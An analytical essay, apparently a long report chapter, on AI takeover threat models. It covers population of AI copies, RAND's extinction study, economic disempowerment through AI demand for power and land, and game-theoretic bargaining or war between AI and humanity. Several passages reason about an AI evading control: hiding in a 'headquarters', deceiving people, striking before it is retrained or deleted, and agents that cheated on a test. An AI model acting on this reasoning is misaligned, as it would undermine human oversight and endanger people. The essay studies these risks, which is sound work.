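10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

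or about 300 million years. That is 300 million copies for one year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply.

These figures are now out of date, and the total depends heavily on its inputs. A model that took a ten-thousandth as much computing power to train, but just as much to run, would yield about 30,000 copies. AI is gaining the skills Karnofsky imagined faster than he assumed, at least in software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, collects METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI models complete about half the time. In 2022, those tasks would take a skilled person 30 seconds, and by early 2026, about 12 hours.

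Karnofsky also assumed that the copies would cooperate against people. The Hugging Face attack makes that easier to believe, since hundreds of agents organised themselves without instructions. But Karnofsky expected AI systems to behave well until they could win, whereas those agents launched a conspicuous attack to cheat on a test.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky argued that AI systems could obtain a safe "headquarters", for instance by having human allies rent property for them, and could hide there or become too dangerous to attack. A very large population of AI copies would still be hard to hide because it would use so much power. A recent AI chip uses about one kilowatt for every 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, 300 million copies would use around 30,000 megawatts, more than Spain was using when its grid collapsed.

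A headquarters would also need chips and spare parts from outside. Karnofsky's argument gives reason to think that enough AI systems could overpower people, but not that they could survive without people. As long as AI systems depended on people, they would do better to capture infrastructure than to destroy it.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer, the lead researcher, explained in Scientific American that the team of three set out to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusions on the three cases:

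| Case | What stands in the way | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and dispersed, and the world's warheads could not irradiate all its farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI went on to reach them | Cannot be ruled out, but the team couldn't tell whether it was likely |
| Deliberate, extreme heating of the planet | A vast industrial effort that would have to stay hidden | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would contribute |

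The third case may disprove the hypothesis, as RAND acknowledged. Vermeer's overall verdict was that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not out of the question. An AI would need all of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
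4. The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The last requirement is hard to meet because a successful attack would undermine it. RAND expected that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would still have to find the survivors, and its drones would need somewhere to recharge.

### Why scattered survivors matter

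The numbers show how far a terrible catastrophe can be from extinction. With 8 billion people alive:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so humanity might survive even the case in the last row. Much depends on where the survivors are. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never meet anyone else. But disasters hit some places harder than others. An island that closed its harbour in time might lose nobody, and its people would keep their families, boats and farming skills.

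At 1% growth a year, 800,000 people would take more than 900 years to recover to 8 billion. RAND warned that a small population would also be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, natural or deliberate. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, likewise says that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

The survivors' prospects depend heavily on whether the AI fails too. If its data centres shut down, people could rebuild at their own pace. A self-sufficient AI would keep running, and people could recover only as far as it let them or failed to notice.

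### Where the study stops

RAND didn't treat infrastructure failure as its own case. If it had, the result would probably have resembled the nuclear case, because some communities already live with little or no grid power and would be the hardest to kill by cutting it off. In a separate exercise, RAND did include an AI that controls water and power supplies, robots, and drones.

A larger limitation is that the study is about extinction, while an AI might only want control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, raised this in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It noted that the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and that this was enough to make the country surrender. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals, including extinction.

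The comparison understates what control requires. The bombing came four days into an invasion by a large army, and the Netherlands surrendered to soldiers who could occupy it. An AI would need an equivalent force, such as robots or human allies. But the main point is sound, and it bears on who would last longer, because conquerors normally keep the power stations running and the staff at work. An AI that took control this way would preserve the human labour it depends on, so it could disempower people many years before it could do without them. A reader of the critique replied, fairly, that RAND had chosen its narrow question deliberately and never meant to reassure people about lesser disasters.

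Another objection in the critique is that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods. This is a good reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but the critique doesn't describe a fourth method that would work.

RAND's first requirement is that the AI wants human extinction, which excludes an indifferent AI. RAND's reason is that none of its three cases could cause extinction by accident. That seems right for an AI that still works inside a human economy, where people would notice the damage and object. It is less convincing for a self-sufficient machine economy that kept expanding for centuries. Cotra lists heat from AI systems' own industry among the problems those systems might have to adapt to, and machines may tolerate conditions that people can't.

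### Would survival without power be a catastrophe?

If an AI's best strategy is to keep people alive and working, the likeliest bad outcome may be survival without power. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three things this could mean. Domination is illegitimate power over people, such as the power to make them work for an AI's ends. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. They can come apart:

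| Possible future | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forces people to run its power stations and mines | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| People live comfortably under AI rulers | Depends on what makes power legitimate | No | Yes |
| People keep Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy | No | No | Largely |
| Infrastructure collapses, AI fails with it, and survivors farm by hand | No | For many | No |

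Forced labour is most likely when an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still needs their work or could be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists, since any AI able to control humanity might already have little reason to. Robots have progressed more slowly than software, which suggests that the zone could exist. An AI might plan better than any government and still need people to replace a pump. Once it had capable enough robots, it would have less reason to control people or to keep them alive.

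Bales takes no position on whether all forms of disempowerment are bad. A cruel dictator who lost control of society would also be disempowered, and few people would object. In the galaxy case, Bales says that whether the result counts as disempowerment depends partly on how undesirable it is, which depends partly on whether the AI systems build something morally worthwhile with the rest.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By that standard, comfortable AI rule could be a greater catastrophe than a future in which survivors farm by hand, if it permanently kept people from choosing another way to live. The survivors might lead far harder lives, but their descendants could rebuild and choose again. Somebody who cares mostly about how lives go from day to day could reasonably disagree.

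Bales considers the arguments for the most radical forms of disempowerment speculative. They generally assume an AI with open-ended goals that takes resources without limit. One exception is the argument that enough AI systems with modest goals could each take a little and together leave people without what they need.

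## Could AI's own consumption leave people short without any attack?

Even if nobody attacked any infrastructure, people could lose access to what they need to live if AI companies bought more electricity, land and chips each year and pushed prices beyond what people could pay. Something like this had begun to happen by late 2026 with memory chips and, in some places, with electricity. Whether it could happen with food depends on how long AI's consumption keeps growing and how much people will be able to pay.

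### What AI uses now

Most estimates of AI's electricity use start from data centres, which also handle email, video and banking. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the standard figures. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption at centres built for AI grew by 50%. World consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centres' share was

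485 ÷ 28,600 = 0.017,

or 1.7%. Elsewhere the IEA gives 1.5%. It expects about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of that year's total.

New supply has easily kept up with data centres so far. IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that solar output alone rose by 600 TWh that year, more than all data centres used. Their use rose by about 70 TWh, less than a tenth of the growth in world demand. Air conditioning will probably matter more than data centres for some time. In the IEA's latest outlook, cooling accounts for 40% of the next decade's rise in useful energy, the energy left after losses (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*).

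The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. But people are using AI more, and for more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If centres built for AI used 50% more electricity and got ten times as much work from each unit, they did fifteen times as much work. Between 2010 and 2018, efficiency did hold consumption down. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres' electricity use rose by only about 6% over that period, while their computing output rose more than sixfold.

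Data centres also need water, mostly for cooling and for generating their electricity. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* put the total at about 560 billion litres a year. That is far below 0.1% of the water people use, most of which goes to farms.

### Local strain and global scarcity

AI could use a small share of the world's electricity or water but a large share of the local supply where data centres are built. The largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to the IEA. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. However, developers won't build all of them, and they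 often ask for larger grid connections than they use at first.

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing power plants can supply them, the cost falls to 8 cents. If the grid has to spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines, the cost rises to 12 cents, unless regulators make the data centre pay for them.

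The second case has happened on PJM, the largest American grid. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power plants for 2025–26 to data centres' present and expected demand. But AI doesn't cause every price increase. According to the IEA, average spot prices in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 because war in the Middle East disrupted gas shipments, while American wholesale prices barely changed.

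The memory-chip shortage is the best example of AI buyers outbidding people worldwide. Manufacturers can earn more by making the fast memory that AI chips need than by making memory for phones. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Phone prices may rise as a result, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

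When prices rise like this, the poorest buyers are the first to go without, even though nobody intended to deprive them. Manufacturers can relieve this shortage by building more factories, and people can keep their old phones. A shortage of land would be harder to relieve, and it could raise the price of food, which people can't put off buying.

### Six doublings

If data centres' consumption kept growing by 17% a year, it would double about every 4.4 years:

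| Doublings | Consumption (TWh) | Share of the world's 2025 electricity | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 1.7% | 2025 |
| 1 | 970 | 3.4% | 2029 |
| 2 | 1,940 | 6.8% | 2034 |
| 3 | 3,880 | 14% | 2038 |
| 4 | 7,760 | 27% | 2043 |
| 5 | 15,520 | 54% | 2047 |
| 6 | 31,040 | 109% | 2051 |

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) similarly project that data centres' electricity consumption, all of which they attribute to AI, will match the rest of the world's by about 2050. If everyone else's use keeps growing by 2 or 3% a year, that date moves to the late 2050s.

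Data centres could use as much electricity as the world generates today without leaving anyone short, because supply grows too. If generation grew 3% a year, it would reach about 61,700 TWh in 2051. Data centres would use 28,700 TWh of that, leaving 33,000 TWh for everyone else, compared with about 28,100 TWh now. But if data centres' use doubled again over the next four years or so, everyone else would have less than 13,000 TWh. On these assumptions, there would be no overall shortage for about 25 years, then a severe one within a few years.

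Steady doubling is an assumption, and each doubling is harder to supply than the last. The sixth would require another 15,500 TWh in 4.4 years, or about 3,500 a year, nearly six times what solar added in its record year. The IEA already sees shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and chips, and notes that data centres now cost more than technology companies can pay for from their own funds. It thinks these limits make very fast growth less likely before 2030, but that growth could exceed its forecast afterwards. Nachtrieb and Smith add that expensive electricity would make AI less profitable and so slow its expansion. That would protect households only if AI companies cut back before households had to, and a company that earns a lot from each kilowatt-hour can keep buying at prices a poor family can't afford.

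### When waste heat would matter

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The amount is tiny beside the warming effect of greenhouse gases, but it would matter if energy use grew enough:

1. The world used 655 exajoules in 2025, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). An exajoule is 10^18 joules.
2. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives 2.08 × 10^13 watts.
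3. Dividing by the Earth's surface, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, gives 0.041 watts per square metre.
4. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the total human-made warming effect at 3.10 watts per square metre.

Energy use would therefore have to grow about 76-fold (3.10 ÷ 0.041) for its heat to match the effect of everything people have done to the climate so far. Matching carbon dioxide alone (2.37 watts) would take roughly sixtyfold growth, which is the figure people sometimes give. Matching all the long-lived greenhouse gases, leaving out the cooling effect of air pollution, would take almost ninetyfold growth.

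Total energy use would also have to double a little over six times to increase 76-fold, but it grew by only 1.3% in 2025. Data centres use 1.7 exajoules of electricity a year, about 0.3% of the total. For them to produce as much heat on their own as that 76-fold increase, their electricity use would have to double almost fifteen times, which would take 65 years at 17% annual growth.

Human activity had warmed the Earth by about 1.4 °C by 2025, so adding the same effect again would cause at least that much further warming in the long run. This would badly harm farming in many places, but it wouldn't end human life. Some longer projections do reach levels of warming that would. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that energy growth of 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15%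 a year would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, but they apply the growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy. Starting from data centres' electricity alone adds about 39 years.

Solar power would add less heat, since much of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. But to supply 76 times today's energy, panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover roughly a third to a half of the world's land. Farms and pastures now cover about a third. People would probably run short of land before heat became a problem. Companies could avoid both problems by moving data centres into orbit, as several plan to do, though nobody has shown that this would be cheap enough.

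### How AI owners could outbid people for land

Higher prices need not hurt people whose incomes rise faster. But Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall below subsistence cost, the least a person must spend to stay alive, if AI could replace human workers in every job, including physical ones.

In a competitive market, employers pay a worker about as much as one more worker would add to output. When AI systems can do any job, building more of them is like adding workers. If those workers have to share the same land and machines, each additional one adds less. Barnett uses a standard formula, shown here with invented exponents:

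output = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1

*A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of workers (human and artificial), *K* the amount of capital such as factories and railways, and *W* the amount of land, which stays fixed. If wages and rents both start at 100, the formula gives:

| What changes | Wage | Rent for a plot of land |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many workers, nearly all of them AI | 16 | 1,600 |
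| 100 times as many workers and 100 times as much capital | 63 | 6,300 |
| The same, with technology that doubles output | 126 | 12,600 |

In every row, a day's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before, even in the last row, where wages have risen by a quarter. If food still needed as much land to grow, workers couldn't afford it. Higher yields would help, but no crop could yield a hundred times as much. Factories that make food from electricity might need far less land than farms do, but they would compete with data centres for power.

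Barnett thinks new technology may keep wages up for many years, but that progress must eventually slow. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, which seems physically impossible. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance of wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Physical limits imply only that growth must end at some point, so they give little support to the 20-year figure. An early crash would have to resemble the case in the first row, with AI systems multiplying much faster than the factories and railways they work with.

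Automation has not had this effect in the past, partly because machines couldn't do everything. Suppose a product takes ten steps and machines do nine of them. Faster machines then make the work of the people who do the tenth step more valuable. Once machines can do that step too, those people compete with something that gets cheaper every year. In some economic models of automation, wages stay high until the share of automated tasks crosses a threshold, and then collapse. If these models are right, good wages in an economy that is 90% automated would be weak evidence that wages will stay good at 100%.

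### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Some economists argue that trade with AI will always benefit people, because people will always have a comparative advantage in something. That is true in simple models, but the benefit can be smaller than the cost of staying alive.

Suppose that in a day a robot can make 100 circuit boards or clean 100 rooms, and a person can make 1 board or clean 4 rooms. The robot is better at both jobs, but its owner gives up one board for each room it cleans, while a person gives up only a quarter of a board. Both sides gain if the person does the cleaning, at any price between a quarter of a board and one board per room. At the highest price, the person earns 4 boards a day instead of 1.

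Now suppose that an AI company would pay 10 boards a day to put solar panels on the land that grows one person's food. A day's food then costs at least 10 boards. Trade has quadrupled the person's income, but they still can't afford enough food to live on.

The wage can't rise above 4 boards because the robot can clean the same rooms for that price. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion for a whole economy. As computing power expands, wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work. If computing becomes cheaper relative to food, those wages buy less food.

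People might still pay extra for a human nurse, priest or musician. Restrepo's model allows for work that only people do, and a commenter on the online post *Wages under superintelligence* points out that people have bought things with no practical use, such as pet rocks. But selling services to one another isn't enough to get food. People also need to own some of the land that produces it or sell something to the landowners.

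### The decline of working horses

Working horses went through something similar. For most of the nineteenth century, railways created more work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. Engines then became small enough for lorries and tractors, and the number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Clark notes that there was still some wage at which every horse could have found work, but it wouldn't have paid for the horse's feed.

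In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter, though nobody bore the animals any ill will. Growing their feed had taken up roughly a quarter of American cropland, which farmers then used for other things.

The comparison with horses shows that a century of rising demand for a kind of worker doesn't guarantee that demand will keep rising. But it leaves out the main protections people have. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, vote, and decide whether to have children.

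### Would people live on capital or taxes?

People own the companies, land and data centres, so they could live on profits and rents instead of wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much richer even as wages collapse. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so the conclusion suits their business. Their reasoning is still sound for people who own enough.

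The poorer half of the world's adults hold about 2% of its wealth, on average a few thousand dollars each. At a 5% annual return, $4,000 brings in $200 a year, or 55 cents a day. If the AI boom raised returns to 30%, the same $4,000 would bring in $1,200 a year, or about $3.30 a day, slightly more than the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. A rise in food prices could easily cancel that gain.

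Governments could make up the difference. In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered how humanity might avoid a "Malthusian" future in which machines compete with people for scarce resources. They argued that under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate everyone who lost out without discouraging production. A tax on land rent could do this, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. In the second row of the table of wages and rents, total rent is more than six times what the whole economy used to produce, so a sixth of it would pay everyone the old average income. That income would buy much less food because land would be so expensive, but governments could raise the tax or ration farmland and electricity directly.

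An economy that could afford this much AI could therefore also afford to feed everyone, but governments might not keep choosing to do so. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that once people's labour has little value, those in power have less incentive to care about them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops this worry into a broader argument. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, but also because these systems can't function without people's work and cooperation. AI could remove that dependence, and votes and complaints might then count for less.

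| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, whose wages buy much of what companies sell | AI systems do the work, and companies sell mainly to one another and to rich owners |
| State | Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey orders to police or fight | Taxes come mainly from AI companies, and AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers |
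| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems produce and pass on much of what people read, so ideas can spread whether or not they help anyone |

When people lose influence over one system, they can lose influence over others too. When an economy needs few workers, strikes lose their force, so workers have less influence on politics. Companies that earn most of the income can spend some of it on lobbying and persuading the public.

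People could lose farmland to AI without any AI intending it. Suppose a data-centre company offers farmers in a dry region three times what their land earns from wheat, and they sell. The local government uses the new tax revenue to cut other taxes and comes to depend on it. When residents ask for a limit on the company's water use, officials refuse because the company might move to the next region. National ministers likewise worry that it might move abroad. AI systems may handle the bids, planning and lobbying exactly as instructed. Each decision makes sense to the people making it, but if enough regions do the same, food becomes scarce.

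*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work and people can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Oil states offer some evidence of how governments behave when they don't depend on their citizens' work. Equatorial Guinea's oil made its rulers rich, but much of its population is still poor. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work but do vote. So a government can keep looking after people whose labour it doesn't need, at least where voters can still remove it. The danger is greatest if people lose their economic value before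 they have a legal right to a share of the income, because they would then have less power to demand one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weak point because millions of hungry people would riot, block construction sites and elect politicians who promised to shut the data centres. For now, AI also depends on tens of millions of workers who could strike. The IEA notes that local opposition is already causing trouble for some data-centre projects. The scenario is more plausible if benefits keep people comfortable while they lose power, so that shortages begin only when protest no longer works.

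### Could slow adoption prevent it?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a technology is invented, companies have to build useful products with it, and users have to change how they work. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric power because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around many small motors. Laws and safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more people to work on directing and checking AI systems.

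AI sales have grown faster than this comparison might suggest. According to the IEA, major providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year. But buying a service is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a mine around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about reorganisation. Robots, which would have to do most of the physical work, still depend heavily on people.

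Slow adoption would give governments time to change tax and property laws, and people time to acquire assets, but this doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is also gradual. Their scenario wouldn't happen if people kept the work of directing and checking AI, because companies would still need to pay them. But an employer will pay a person to check an AI's work only if the person catches mistakes that another AI would miss, or if the law requires a human signature. As AI improves, people may catch fewer such mistakes, and any country that requires the signature will face competition from countries that don't.

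The two views lead to different predictions about the share of national income that goes to workers, which governments already publish. Worldwide, it is a little over half. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the share may drift but should stay substantial. If machines are replacing people throughout the economy, it should fall towards zero, although in the threshold models most of the fall could come late.

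## Would a powerful AI bargain with people or leave them alone?

An AI might do better by bargaining for what people have than by taking it by force, which would weaken the case for an attack. Fighting would destroy power stations, factories and data centres that the AI could have used, and people might give up a great deal to avoid it. An AI too strong to need an agreement might also leave people alone, because it would lose so little by sparing them.

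### Why there is usually a deal

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how political scientists went from picturing states as simply seeking victory to seeing war as a failure of bargaining. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that as long as war destroys lives or resources, some range of settlements is better for both sides than fighting, whatever the odds of winning and the exact losses, which makes it puzzling that anyone fights.

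Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about an opponent's plans, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Suppose such an AI and humanity both want the world's farmland, which is worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and the winner would take everything. Whoever won, the war would cost the AI 0.05 and people 0.1. By fighting,

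the AI expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and

people expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

The AI therefore accepts any share above 0.85, and people would concede everything rather than fight. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from 0.85 to 1 for the AI's share. A split of 0.9 for the AI and 0.1 for people would leave both better off than a war. The range is 0.15 wide, which equals the combined loss that war would cause the two sides.

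In Goldstein's own formula, war instead destroys a proportion *d* of the resource, so a side that wins with probability *p* expects *p* × (1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.15 and the AI has a 0.9 chance of winning, the AI expects 0.765 and people expect 0.085. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as before, but people now refuse any deal that leaves them less than 0.085. Subtracting a fixed amount is better for modelling losses that people suffer whoever wins, such as deaths, while Goldstein's formula is better for modelling damage to the resource itself.

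A peaceful bargain can still displace people. A bargaining range shows that a deal exists, but not where in the range the two sides would settle, and an AI that could make a single final offer would demand nearly everything. The model also assumes that halving a side's land halves its value to that side. If people needed a fifth of the farmland to feed themselves, they would slowly starve under an AI that insisted on 85%, so they would have little to lose by fighting.

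### Disagreement about who would win

Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about the AI's chance of winning a war. If the AI still puts its chance at 0.9 but people put it at only 0.6, people expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war and will concede at most 0.7. The AI won't accept less than 0.85, so no deal is possible. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate is less than 0.15 above people's estimate. If people instead overestimate the AI's chance, they concede more than they need to, but there is no war.

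Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. There has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and some weapons that work on people, such as germs, don't affect machines. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who assume that AI will always be docile would see no reason to negotiate.

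Either side might also bluff. An AI could exaggerate its strength to get a better offer, and people who suspected this might discount a true warning.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war can still fight if one can't be trusted to keep its word. Suppose the farmland yields 1 unit a year for ten years. The AI has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, and an upgrade next year will raise that to 90%. A war causes the same losses as before, and the winner keeps the land for the remaining years.

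- If people fight now, they expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 units.
- If they make peace, they get at most 1 unit this year. From next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 = 8.05 of the remaining 9 units by fighting, so it would leave people at most 0.95. Their total is at most 1.95.

An even split for ten years would give each side 5 units, which is more than either expects from fighting now. But the AI would have no reason to keep to that split after the upgrade. People know this, so they do better to attack beforehand, for instance by switching the AI off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a more dangerous opponent.

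AI systems could gain strength quickly because developers give them more computing power, some abilities appear abruptly during training, and AI helps to build better AI. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argued that when power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain. In the example, if the upgrades were small, people would have less to fear from each one, and the AI could compensate them with a slightly better offer in the meantime.

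The AI can foresee a first strike by people and try to act before it. This weakens the argument that an AI that still depends on human industry should wait until it can manage without it. Waiting makes sense only if the AI expects to be left running, rather than deleted or retrained by its developer next month.

Some of the most obvious compromises would change the balance of power. People would want a reliable off-switch, but agreeing to one would weaken the AI, which would then have to trust people to honour the rest of the deal. If people instead let the AI improve itself a little, they would have to trust a stronger AI.

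Goldstein adds that a war between people and AI might be hard to limit once it began. Armies often spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Both sides might still spare the electricity supply, since for now they both need it.

### When the AI is almost certain to win

With fixed costs, the most that people could keep in any deal is

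(1 − the AI's chance of winning) + the AI's cost of fighting.

Both terms shrink as the AI becomes more powerful:

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the AI has no reason to offer anything. Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AI systems dramatically stronger than humanity, and compares that case to people stepping on anthills. Bargaining therefore offers very little protection against the AI systems people fear most, and the most protection against those that would find a war risky.

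How bad a tiny share would be for people depends on what they and the AI are dividing. Nearly everyone would starve if people had only 0.0002 of the world's farmland, but 0.0002 of the sun's output is over 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Legal rights for AI

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely, including measuring AI systems' abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow, and giving AI systems a territory in a place such as Antarctica. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), he and the law professor Peter Salib also propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have.

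They start from the present legal position, in which an AI is its developer's property and the developer may delete it at will. They describe the resulting conflict with invented payoffs, where an "attack" by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

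People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking is worth 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side does nothing, attacking is worth 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion.

A treaty not to attack wouldn't solve the problem either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small agreements. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. The AI would benefit from such contracts only if it could own what it earned and sue anyone who damaged it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damage. They think political rights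 are probably unnecessary.

In their model, each side earns 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from an unopposed attack. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

A right not to be deleted would be less reliable, they argue, because it only moves value from people to the AI without creating any. Suppose an unopposed attack on the AI were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000. The AI would need at least 1,000 of that for obeying to be as good for it as fighting, which would leave people with 2,999. People could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so the arrangement would fail.

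The model makes trade look safer than it is. Even with contracts available, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because attacking then yields 1,000 and continuing to trade yields nothing. The rights create a peaceful outcome that both sides prefer, but each has to believe that the other will choose it. The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned from trade, whereas a real AI could trade for years, keep the proceeds, and then attack.

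The result also depends on how long each side expects the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein ignore this for simplicity and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the chance of an early end is very small. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trade that it was the last, the expected total would be 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and an attack would again look better. A fast-improving AI might well expect the trade to end because it would stop needing people.

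Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy fails if people have nothing to offer, and that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity may have no use for the remedy. They think people's work could stay valuable for a long time through comparative advantage. But as the example of the room-cleaning robot showed, what people gain from trade may not cover the cost of food.

Giving AI systems property rights might also speed up the gradual crowding out of people, because the systems could then buy land and electricity for their own purposes. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so the law could then deter them with fines. Fines would help against theft and violence, but they wouldn't stop a company or an AI from legally outbidding people for farmland.

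The proposal is most useful while AI systems are dangerous but still need people. A misaligned AI that could earn computing time openly would then have less reason to steal it.

### Would an AI trade with ants?

A common objection to the idea that a powerful AI would bargain with people is that people don't trade with ants. On this view, a superintelligent AI would have as little to gain from people as people have from ants, and could take whatever it wanted.

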